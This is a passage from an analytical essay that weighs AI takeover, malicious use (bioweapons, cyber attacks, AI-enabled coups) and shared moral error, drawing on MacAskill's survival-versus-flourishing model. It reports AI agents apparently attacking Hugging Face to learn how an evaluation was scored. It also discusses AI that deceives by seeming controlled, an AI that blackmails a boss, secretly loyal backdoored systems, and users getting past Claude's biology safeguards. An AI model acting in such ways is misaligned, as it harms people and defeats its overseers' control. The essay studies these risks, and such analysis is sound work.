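A shared moral error would be unlikely to prompt such pauses. After a break-in, the victim is angry, and the developer is embarrassed and wants to prevent another. But a developer that sees nothing wrong with eating meat has no reason to stop training when a newer model's answers condemn it less often than an older model's did.

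The response to visible failures is only partly reassuring, because it depends on someone noticing them. OpenAI says it discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the attack, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about systems that deceive people by appearing to be under control. The first visible failure of such a system might come too late for a pause to help.

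### Whether AI has any reason to seek power

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that fears of an AI takeover project animal motives onto machines. Living things must constantly maintain themselves or die, and they compete for what they need. Natural selection has therefore given them a drive to survive, gather resources and, in many social species, dominate rivals. Language models, by contrast, don't maintain their own hardware or look for electricity, and developers and users select them for being useful. Heylighen thinks this makes them submissive, often to the point of flattering their users, and he concludes that nobody needs to worry about AI wanting to enslave or exterminate humanity.

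Heylighen also disputes the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal. The standard example is Nick Bostrom's superintelligence that turns the whole universe, people included, into paperclips. Heylighen replies that intelligence cannot work without values, because values determine which possibilities deserve attention. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000^500, or 10^2000, possible 500-word answers, too many for any computer to evaluate. A language model can still produce an answer because it has learned from human writing what people find relevant, and it picks up human values in the process.

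This is a good reason to doubt that a system trained on human text would end up with a goal as alien as making paperclips, but a weaker reason to think the system would be safe. By Heylighen's own figures, chess has more possible games than any computer could examine, yet chess programs use shortcuts to beat people without learning anything about human welfare. He would reply that such shortcuts work only in narrow fields. But even in open-ended work, a sense of what is relevant can help an agent find an effective plan without ruling out a harmful one.

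Humans could lose control of an AI that has no drive to dominate. Heylighen himself says that an AI may take unethical steps toward a goal set by a well-meaning user. He imagines a system that tries to save its user's job by finding material to blackmail the boss. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack fits this pattern. METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked. Heylighen expects guardrails to prevent obvious wrongs such as blackmail, but he admits that users can sometimes get around them. MIRI sees the danger in the same kind of reasoning by much more capable AI, because power is useful for a great many goals.

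Researchers also disagree about what kinds of AI will be selected. Heylighen assumes that people will keep selecting AI for usefulness, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think competition could favour systems that spread well and are hard to remove. Both may be right in different settings. A company keeps a customer-service model because it pleases customers, but an agent that copies itself from server to server outside anyone's control lasts only if it avoids deletion.

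Heylighen also argues that language models cannot suffer because they have no vulnerable, self-maintaining process for events to help or harm, and that concern about their suffering distracts from more serious problems. On this view, the mistreatment of digital minds is not yet a possible case of shared moral error, though he does not claim that only biological organisms could have experiences. If he is wrong, a society that accepted his argument could mistreat such minds without believing it was doing anything wrong.

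### Who inherits the future

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), one of Forethought's *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill disputes the assumption, often made in the control-first argument, that a takeover would leave the universe empty. He starts with ordinary extinction. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. If both chances are 50%, the region stays empty in only a quarter of cases. If the replacements would be as good as humanity on average, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less in the long run than it first appears.

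An AI takeover would probably leave a replacement for human civilisation immediately, because the AI systems would go on building a civilisation of their own. Anyone who calls the takeover bad in the long run must judge that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill suspects that most readers will agree. He argues that they are then judging the quality of a future civilisation, so they cannot dismiss all such judgements as hopeless, including comparisons between human futures with different values.

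An AI that filled the universe with paperclips would leave nothing that matters on almost any moral view. A human civilisation that kept trillions of digital minds in misery could be even worse, because paperclips do not suffer. This doesn't make an AI takeover attractive, since an AI civilisation might also keep miserable minds as labour, but it does mean that human control alone cannot guarantee the better outcome.

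Some people hope that a more intelligent civilisation would be morally wiser than ours. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this would keep humans safe only if reason can discover moral truths, acting on those truths is good for humans, and AI systems choose to act on them. The second condition might fail if, for example, an AI devoted to the wellbeing of all life decided that the resources humans use could produce more wellbeing elsewhere. That condition is irrelevant to MacAskill's question, since a civilisation could be better overall and still be terrible for humans. The other two conditions are too uncertain to rely on.

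In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they care about the strange minds humanity might one day build or meet, and believe that rushing to superintelligence would ruin hopes for those minds as well. Their case therefore doesn't rest on a preference for humans, and they have made the comparison that MacAskill asks for. But their argument that most possible goals are incompatible with human life doesn't establish how much value an AI civilisation would contain. That requires a view about which goals training is likely to produce and which kinds of mind matter.

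Two considerations favour human control even if the comparison is close. A takeover could kill or subjugate everyone, and MacAskill accepts that special obligations to people alive today generally favour preventing such catastrophes. People who keep control can also later share power with AI systems they have come to trust, but they are unlikely to regain control once they lose it.

### From control first to control only

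Those who make the leading arguments for putting control first do not conclude that control is enough. D'Alessandro thinks there are excellent reasons to want AI to behave morally, and he would put safety ahead of morality only when the risk of catastrophe is great enough. He does not rule out building an AI that would kill five people to perfect a technology of immense benefit to humanity, though many would call such an AI unsafe. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI to help people form better-informed preferences and to consider different moral views, perhaps by imitating a parliament in which each view has representatives.

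Such a parliament would protect against some shared errors better than simply obeying the majority would. People who think animals matter morally would have seats even where most voters disagreed with them. But someone has to decide which views and stakeholders get seats, and a society that regards digital minds as tools will not think to include them. A system that adapts to evolving moral views has a similar weakness, because it will follow its society when those views get worse.

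Putting control first is justified only if moral questions can safely wait until control is secure. A comment on *Model integrity MAI on value alignment* defends roughly this order because AI that follows instructions is safer in the short term and could later help people get value alignment right. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* argues that solving alignment does not require building AI that people would trust with arbitrary power. Both are sensible ways to keep the technical problem manageable, but neither addresses what people with reliable AI will do before moral questions are settled.

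Forethought describes how a dominant power might use AGI to make its own values last. It might align an AGI with a constitution, give the AGI the means to enforce that constitution, store copies in several places, and reload the original to check whether later versions had drifted. The plan depends on intent alignment working extremely well, so success at controlling AI could begin the period when a shared moral error is hardest to correct.

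Other problems would also remain. *Alignment is not all you need* warns that competition to deploy AI first could keep companies from properly using a solution to alignment even if they had one. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse list AI takeover alongside takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, new weapons, the rights of digital beings, and the danger that AI will distort society's collective reasoning. MacAskill wants advanced AI that is "not merely corrigible", or willing to accept correction, but also has good and reflective values.

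MIRI's proposed delay would help with both misalignment and shared moral error, because it would give people more time for safety research and moral argument. Some enthusiasts for rapid development object that every year of delay puts another galaxy out of humanity's reach. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that extinction could put the whole cosmos out of reach, and they would develop AI slowly enough to keep existential risk negligible, for example below 0.001% per century. People who care only about control would end the delay once the systems were reliably obedient, while those who also fear shared moral error would want to use the time to examine the values the systems would serve.

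## The case for malice

Even if developers learned to make AI reliably obedient, some of the people instructing it might want to do harm. One person with a powerful enough system can act against everyone else's wishes, so malice can be dangerous even if most people are right about ethics.

### Why one willing actor is enough

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that when many people have access to a dangerous technology, just one of them can cause great devastation. They give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world. In 1995 its members released a poison on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800.

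Suppose 1,000 people or groups could carry out a catastrophic attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of attempting one in any year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody tries that year is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of at least one attempt. With 10,000 such actors, at least one attempt would be almost certain.

Many attempts would fail. But if there is about one attempt a year and only one in a hundred leads to a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe is about 1% a year, or roughly 10% over a decade and 63% over a century.

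The independence assumption fails when something makes many actors dangerous at once, such as a war, a new ideology or the theft of a model without safeguards. Suppose nobody attacks in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth each actor has a 1% chance of attacking. The average chance per actor is still 0.1% a year, but the chance of at least one attack in a randomly chosen year falls from 63% to about 10%. There would be about ten attacks in the bad year, though, which might overwhelm hospitals and police forces that could have coped with one.

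Differences between independent actors have the opposite effect. If one of the thousand is certain to attack this year and the other 999 never would, the average is again 0.1%, but an attack is certain. The 63% is therefore a rough guide that could be too high or too low.

Attackers also look for weak points. If a building has a hundred doors and one is unlocked, someone who tries a door at random gets in 1% of the time, but a burglar who tries them all gets in every time. Safeguards that prevent nearly all accidents can likewise fail against a determined person. According to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, Anthropic found that some people doing suspicious biological research got around Claude's restrictions after it had blocked their first requests.

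This makes malice harder to guard against than an accident, but not necessarily harder than shared moral error, because a malicious attacker at least faces people trying to stop him.

### Attacks by small groups

Biological weapons are the main worry because a disease can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skill and access needed to create new pathogens, and they fear that AI assistants could multiply that number many times. They also think attackers have the advantage. Within 100 days of scientists identifying COVID-19's omicron variant, about one in four Americans and one in two Europeans had caught it.

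In the best experiment on novices, AI helped much less than experts had expected. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that model virus production. About half could use the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025, without the models' usual safety filters. The others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. A panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

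So few people succeeded that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If AI increased the number of capable attackers by the same factor, from 1,000 to 1,400, the yearly chance of at least one attempt in the earlier calculation would rise from 63% to about 75%.

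The models in the trial are now out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined the participants' conversations with them. It found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was probably not the only thing that held the novices back. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, which makes the trial less reassuring, though a novice may still be unable to carry out good advice.

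People who already have expertise seem to benefit more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce and use a known weapon, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts whose skills are now the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Anthropic treats the model as having crossed the lower threshold, partly as a precaution, but judges that it has not crossed the higher one. In June it said that the previous model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

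Anthropic asked specialists to test how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone planning a catastrophe. The biologists gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves experts meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet rated any of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading specialist.

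In another of its tests, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Only two of the biologists specialised in plant diseases, but graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating said the task would have been impossible without the model.

The model still made serious mistakes, including giving quantities that turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge it were more likely to catch these mistakes. That fits the view of Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, who told The Guardian that AI amplifies existing expertise. But Anthropic's conclusions come mostly from its own tests. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's judgement on chemical and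 biological weapons, calls for new tests developed with third parties and for independent risk assessments.

Evidence of real misuse is harder to interpret. Digi24 reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in September in which researchers in unnamed countries tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics, so it isn't clear how many of the researchers meant harm. Indian police investigated a case last year where harmful intent was more apparent, a suspected plot in which a doctor and others used chatbots to look for information about the poison ricin. Nobody has established whether the answers helped them.

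RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) notes that scientists have used AI to design new viruses, but these infect bacteria, not people. An attacker would also need equipment and materials. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that distinguishes lone attackers from states. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but against a state, other countries mostly have to rely on deterrence.

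If AI mainly helps people who already have expertise and laboratories, safeguards are least able to stop the attackers who gain most from it. But there are far fewer than 1,000 such attackers, and a government has more to lose than a cult if others retaliate or the disease spreads to its own population. The probability of an attack therefore depends on whether AI turns many novices into capable attackers or makes a few capable attackers more dangerous. The evidence so far suggests the second, but the studies of novices used models that are now a generation old.

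Cyber attacks need no laboratory, so a small group can more easily act on good advice or have the AI system carry out the attack itself. Anthropic says its new model, Mythos 5.1, has the strongest cyber abilities of any it has released, and it limits direct access to vetted users. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has filters that block risky requests, and Anthropic has found no critical way around them. The underlying model is slightly easier to misuse than Claude Opus 5 in one respect, because it more readily accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot check.

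The same abilities help defenders. Anthropic sells a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to find flaws in a customer's code and suggest repairs. Software companies can often fix a flaw everywhere within days, whereas nobody can recall a biological virus once it is spreading. A cyber attack is therefore less likely than a pandemic to kill people on a global scale. But it could let a small group steal an advanced AI model, which would be useful if they had more ambitious plans.

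### Seizing power with AI

A person who wants to rule a country usually needs soldiers to obey, officials to administer the law and workers to keep the economy going, and all of them can refuse. The researcher Tom Davidson argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing their jobs. He describes how someone might then seize power in Robert Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025). Plotters might use AI to turn a country's existing armed forces against its government, a private group might build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader might use AI to dismantle the checks on his power.

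Someone might also build secret loyalties into AI systems while developing them. An army could then buy a system that passed every test and followed every order until its real controller told it to do something else. The army would call the system misaligned, but the system would be doing what its real controller wanted. This danger therefore comes from malice, and research that made AI more obedient would not remove it.

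The calculation with 1,000 actors doesn't apply here because few people are in a position to seize a powerful country. Suppose there are ten, each with a 1% chance of trying in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one attempt is a little under 10% a year. But the ten would watch one another closely, and one who feared a rival was about to try might try first. If he succeeded, the others might never get the chance.

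A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that a human coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust their AI and could not easily use other people to control it. If that is right, a world with many would-be dictators is also at greater risk from misalignment.

### What malevolent and fanatical leaders want

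The case for malice depends on severity as well as probability. A company that uses miserable digital minds for office work wants the work, and it might accept happier minds if they cost no more, whereas a sadist wants the misery itself. With the same resources, someone who aims at suffering could produce much more of it than someone who doesn't notice or care.

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) discuss people with extreme levels of Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for gain), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They argue that Hitler, Mao and Stalin all showed such traits. People like this often crave power, and their ruthlessness can help them get it. Althaus and Baumann imagine a Hitler or a Stalin with obedient AGI and technology that made him immortal, and with nobody left to keep his cruelty in check.

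It is hard to tell how much these leaders' personalities mattered. Althaus and Baumann admit that people may notice signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm and miss them in leaders who did good. They also concede that fanatical ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than individual personalities. They focus on personality partly because tens of millions of people already work against those ideologies. But ideology cannot explain everything, since Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's beliefs and did far less harm.

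*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* focuses on beliefs instead. It defines a fanatic as someone who is absolutely certain they are right, divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. It finds that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest episodes of deliberate mass killing since 1800, and that fanatical actors were responsible for about 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period. These figures rest on the judgement of writers who say they are not historians, but only large errors would change the general picture.

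The essay also reports a survey of 1,084 people about punishment. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% agreed that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever, and they gave similar answers to related questions. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the figure was 19–25%. Most of these people would probably never act on such a view even if they could, but AI might let someone do so. The essay concludes that the worst futures may come from fanatics with intent-aligned AI rather than from misaligned AI.

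Fanatics are in a weak position today. By the essay's count, only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan are clearly ruled by fanatical ideologies, and together they have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output. Dogmatism also tends to hold back science and deter allies. A fanatic is therefore more likely to gain control of advanced AI by rising to power in a leading country, or by stealing a model, than by building one in a country fanatics already rule.

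The essay's list of atrocities is less useful for comparing malice with shared moral error, because it covers only intentional mass killings of people since 1800. It leaves out factory farming, which the essay calls arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time, and most of the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed more than 15 million people, mostly before 1800. These are some of the clearest cases of harm that whole societies accepted as normal, so the list cannot show that fanatics have done more damage than ordinary people with mistaken values.

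The essay gives a reason to concentrate on intentional harm. As technology improves, people gain more control over the world, so accidents and natural disasters should matter less and the aims of powerful people should matter more. This is plausible, but it doesn't favour malice over shared error. The owners of digital minds might be as powerful as any fanatic, and they might cause harm while wanting only cheap labour.

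### The Holocaust as a test case

No leader, however malevolent, has yet been able to carry out a great atrocity alone. The largest atrocities needed thousands or millions of participants, many of whom thought their actions were right or at least acceptable. Much of the harm that people blame on malice may therefore be due to shared moral error. The Holocaust, in which the Nazi regime murdered six million Jews, is a good test of whether malice and shared moral error can be separated.

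Hitler looks like a clear case of malice. According to the essay on fanaticism, he set out his racial theories and openly advocated violence in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, almost a decade before he came to power. Althaus and Baumann add evidence of personal sadism. Hitler had the executioners of the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 film their agonising deaths, and his minister Albert Speer said Hitler watched the film again and again.

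But Hitler also seems to have believed his racial theories. He knew that his victims suffered and wanted them to suffer, but he thought it was right. Whether he knew that he was doing harm therefore depends on whether "harm" means hurting people or wronging them. The same is true of anyone who sincerely wants to create a hell for evil people.

His followers had more varied motives. The essay on fanaticism describes the followers of such movements as often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. Some are true believers, some go along with the group, and others are cynical opportunists. A true believer who helped run a death camp was acting on a shared moral error. An opportunist who knew it was murder and did the same work to win promotion was acting from malice, in the broad sense that includes indifference.

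Whether the Holocaust was a shared moral error also depends on whose beliefs count. The error was widespread enough within the Nazi movement to make mass murder seem justified, but the victims and many people in the countries fighting Germany knew it was a crime. A future civilisation with a single dominant culture might have no outsiders to recognise such an error.

In the Holocaust, malice and shared moral error probably depended on each other. Widespread antisemitism might not have led to genocide without Hitler and the other leaders, who could not have carried it out without people who believed in the cause or accepted it. If both were necessary, then removing either would have prevented the Holocaust, and it makes no sense to ask what share of the six million deaths each one caused. Attributing all of the deaths to malice and then all of them to shared error counts them twice.

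This history is good evidence against blaming past atrocities on a few wicked individuals, but it is a weaker guide to the future. If Davidson is right, a ruler with enough AI will no longer need soldiers and officials who believe in him. A future Hitler might not have to persuade anyone, because his machines would do as he told them. A malicious ruler would gain more from this than a society with a shared moral error, where few people would have refused to take part anyway.

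A malicious person would first have to gain control of the AI. If he used a coup or theft, he might need only a few accomplices. If he was an elected leader who removed the limits on his power step by step, he would need many voters and officials to tolerate each step. Public beliefs would then matter a great deal until he no longer needed the public's support.

Preventing this takes more than watching for people who look like extremists. A comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that confident, mainstream worldviews can also lead to mass violence. It cites the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers. It is also possible to mistake reformers for dangerous fanatics. Cassam (2021) notes in *Fanaticism* that radical campaigners against slavery called themselves fanatics. The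 essay on fanaticism would not count everyone with strong convictions. Its example is Martin Luther King, who held radical views but stayed open to evidence and rejected violence. A frightened government might be less careful, and if it used AI to keep everyone it considered a fanatic away from power, it might stop the next Hitler but might also silence the people who were right about its own moral errors.

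## Comparing the losses in numbers

Ranking the three dangers by severity requires a common scale for an AI takeover, a tyranny and a prosperous society with mistaken values. MacAskill proposed one in 2025, in a model that compares near-total catastrophes with disappointing futures. The model provides the best numerical argument for ranking shared error as the greatest danger.

### Surviving and Flourishing

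In the model, surviving (*S*) is the probability that the world avoids a near-total loss of the future's value this century. Flourishing (*F*) is the expected value of the future if the world avoids that loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is then roughly *S* × *F*.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and gives it a value of 1. The extinction of all life that began on Earth has a value of 0. A near-total loss is any event by 2100 that makes a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero almost certain, such as an AI takeover that leaves nothing worthwhile.

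Gambles define the values in between. A future is worth 0.1 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

Suppose someone removed all risk of a near-total loss. *S* would rise to 1 and the expected value would rise from *S* × *F* to *F*, a gain of *F*(1 − *S*). If someone instead made every surviving future as good as the best feasible one, *F* would rise to 1 and the expected value would rise from *S* × *F* to *S*, a gain of *S*(1 − *F*). The second gain divided by the first is:

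*S*(1 − *F*) / *F*(1 − *S*)

For illustration, MacAskill sets *S*, the chance of survival, at 0.8 and *F*, the value of the future if we survive, at 0.1 of the best feasible future's value. Perfecting the surviving futures would then gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 72% of the best feasible future's value. This is 36 times the gain from removing all risk of catastrophe, which is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. On these numbers, raising *F* from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as making survival certain.

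The two gains, *S* − *SF* and *F* − *SF*, are equal when *S* = *F*. Otherwise, raising the lower quantity to 1 gains more. If *F* were 0.9 and *S* still 0.8, perfecting the surviving futures would gain 8% and making survival certain would gain 18%, so the ratio of the first gain to the second would fall to about 0.44.

A reader of MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) objected that getting through this century is not enough, because humanity could still die out in a later one. MacAskill replied that later risks reduce the gains from survival and from flourishing equally. If the chance of surviving all later centuries is *L*, both gains are multiplied by *L*, which cancels out of their ratio. The reply works as long as nothing people do now changes *L*, an assumption Forethought makes for simplicity.

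### Estimates of survival

MacAskill considers it widely agreed that humanity will probably survive the century. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* he cites two estimates of the chance of human extinction, about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind at 16%. All three figures cover every cause, including pandemics and nuclear war, but the first two exclude catastrophes that humanity would survive.

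The largest survey on AI alone is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, with 2,778 respondents who had published in leading AI venues. One group of respondents estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and its median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Its median was 10%, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. This inconsistency suggests that many respondents had no firm probability in mind. They also answered in 2023, long before the incidents of 2026.

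The ratio moves a great deal with these estimates. Each row below treats one of them as the whole chance of a near-total loss.

| Chance of a near-total loss | Ratio if *F* = 0.1 | Ratio if *F* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (superforecasters) | 891 | 99 |
| 4% (Metaculus) | 216 | 24 |
| 5% (AI researchers, general question) | 171 | 19 |
| 10% (AI researchers, loss of control) | 81 | 9 |
| 16% (Ord) | 47 | 5.3 |
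| 20% (MacAskill's illustration) | 36 | 4 |
| 50% | 9 | 1 |
| 90% (MIRI's research leaders say more than this) | 1 | 0.11 |

MacAskill accepts that his argument fails for people who think a catastrophe very likely. One of them, a commenter who works full-time on alignment, replied that no estimate below 10% can be defended after a detailed look at the problem, and that people become more pessimistic the longer they study it. Another commenter suspected a selection effect, since people who reject the arguments for doom have little reason to stay in the field or publicise their views. But the estimate of *F* matters more than this dispute, because if *F* is 0.1, the ranking is the same whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 80%.

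### Why Flourishing might be low

MacAskill puts *F* below 10%. To explain why it could be so low, *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people. They are very happy and free to live almost as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

They argue that even this society could have lost most of what was possible. It might be far too small, or it might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs. It might use up its resources too fast because it cares too little about later generations. It might also fill its worlds with copies of one ideal life when variety was part of what made life valuable. The inhabitants might not be unhappy about any of this, or even notice it.

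Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be more like a product of many factors than a sum, so a very low score on one factor would make the whole future far less valuable. If the factors were added instead, a society could have several flaws and still do well. In their toy model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than 99.9% of the alternatives scores about 0.48, so the average future is worth about 6.5% as much.

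That figure depends heavily on the number of factors, which nobody knows. With two factors, the average future would be worth about 26% of one at the same high percentile, and with ten, about 2%. The figure also depends on whether the factors are independent. If the five factors always had the same score, perhaps because one decision settled them all, the average future would be worth about 17% of the best.

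In a reply to a commenter, MacAskill concluded from this that having a single decision-maker could be an advantage. If value is a product of several factors, it helps when success on one goes with success on the others, and a single decision-maker would make that more likely. He said he was torn, because he shares the usual preference for spreading power widely. Acting on the argument would also make a tyranny easier to establish.

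It is also unclear how many of the things people value multiply together. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the future to a life that is excellent except for chronic pain or severe depression, and suggest that such a life may be much closer to an average one than to the best one. That is plausible for pain, but a person with an excellent life and no ear for music has lost very little. The product model suits factors that can spoil everything else, but it exaggerates the damage from missing a good that other goods can replace.

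### Fussy and easygoing moral views

How far the average future falls short also depends on which moral view is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "fussy" if it implies that very few futures, say fewer than 1%, would reach half the value of the best, and "easygoing" if it implies that many would. Both definitions assume that people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best.

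The total view in population ethics is unbounded, because each additional happy life adds value and the total has no upper limit. It is also very fussy, meaning that few futures come close to the best possible one. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even filling every reachable galaxy with happy people might be far from the best outcome, since some other use of the same matter and energy could produce far more wellbeing.

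On a bounded view, value has a ceiling. Suppose common-sense utopia reaches 80% of that ceiling, so a billion more planets like it could add at most the remaining 20%. If surviving reliably led to this utopia, *F* would be 0.8. With *S* also at 0.8, the ratio would be 1.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that few bounded views are this easygoing. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably tiny compared with everything elsewhere. Each extra planet then adds about as much value as the one before, so the view is in practice as fussy as the total view. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, and the view counts good and bad things separately with a limit on each, one star system of misery could cancel more than half the value of an otherwise perfect universe.

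The easygoing version subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, which has strange results of its own. A million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of equally intense happiness would together be worth nothing, but adding a common-sense utopia around a single star would make the whole count as mostly great.

Fussy views have strange results too. On an unbounded fussy view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this can seem fanatical and that their own conclusion is not intuitively obvious. Many people will be more confident that the gamble is a mistake than they are in any theory of how to add up value. If they also expect survivors to build something like common-sense utopia, they have a reason to think *F* is much higher than 10%.

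Someone unsure which view is right could average them. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on each of two bounded views and 0.0001 on an unbounded one. If all three views are equally likely, the average is about 0.53. If *F* had that value and *S* were 0.8, the ratio would be about 3.5.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this method because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. By this method, the discovery should have cut the weight of unbounded views in ordinary choices to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd. The methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible give unbounded views more influence, but they draw no firm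 conclusion from these methods.

The choice of moral view can even determine whether a future counts as survival in the model. On the unbounded view, common-sense utopia has a value of 0.0001, which is within Forethought's margin for "near zero". A society that irrevocably settled for it this century would therefore count as a failure to survive, along with extinction, although it would be a great success on the bounded views.

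### From the shortfall to shared moral error

Each side of MacAskill's comparison contains more than one danger, so his illustration doesn't show that shared moral error is 36 times as great a danger as misalignment. Failures of Surviving include a pandemic that terrorists start on purpose. They exclude AI takeovers in which the AI systems build a civilisation worth 1% of the best feasible future, because the world would then have "survived" with very low Flourishing.

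The shortfall in *F* also has several causes. It includes some of the worst results of malice, such as AI-enabled coups, and the damage done by people who know what is right and ignore it. A political system might also let a powerful minority overrule people who know better. Competition could do damage if whoever reached other star systems first could claim them. A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026) added that some groups might threaten to destroy what others value in order to get their way.

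Treating *F* as the product of two numbers, *M* and *P*, is one way to separate shared moral error from the other obstacles. *M* is how good the future would be, as a share of the best feasible future, if people acted on their society's values without obstruction. *P* is the fraction of that value that remains after the damage from dictators, competition and threats. Suppose that *M* is 0.2 and *P* is 0.5, so that *F* is 0.1 as before. Correcting the society's values would raise *F* to 0.5 and gain 32% of the best feasible future's value, 16 times the gain from making survival certain. Removing every other obstacle would raise *F* to 0.2 and gain 8%, 4 times the gain from certain survival.

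If *M* were 0.5 and *P* were 0.2, the two results would be swapped, and malice and competition would account for more of the shortfall than shared error. *F* would still be 0.1 and the overall ratio would still be 36. The separate gains of 32% and 8% add up to only 40% because the other 32% of the possible 72% comes only if the society fixes both problems.

When *F* is a product like this, *P* cancels out and the ratio for shared moral error alone is *S*(1 − *M*) / *M*(1 − *S*). Correcting a society's values is worth more than removing every risk of a near-total loss only if *M* is lower than *S*. If *S* is 0.8, shared error is the larger problem as long as prevailing values reduce the future's value by more than a fifth, which many people who worry about digital minds or animals would find easy to believe. But a low *F* does not by itself show that shared error is the larger problem. Someone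 who thinks that *F* is 0.1 because a dictator will probably take over does not thereby have a reason to fear shared error more than extinction.

### Shortfall without harm

The model measures distance from the best feasible future, and a society can be very far from it without harming anyone. Moorhouse himself wrote in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that the joy, freedom and discovery in a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best would be real and could far exceed everything good in history so far, even though such a future may sound barren.

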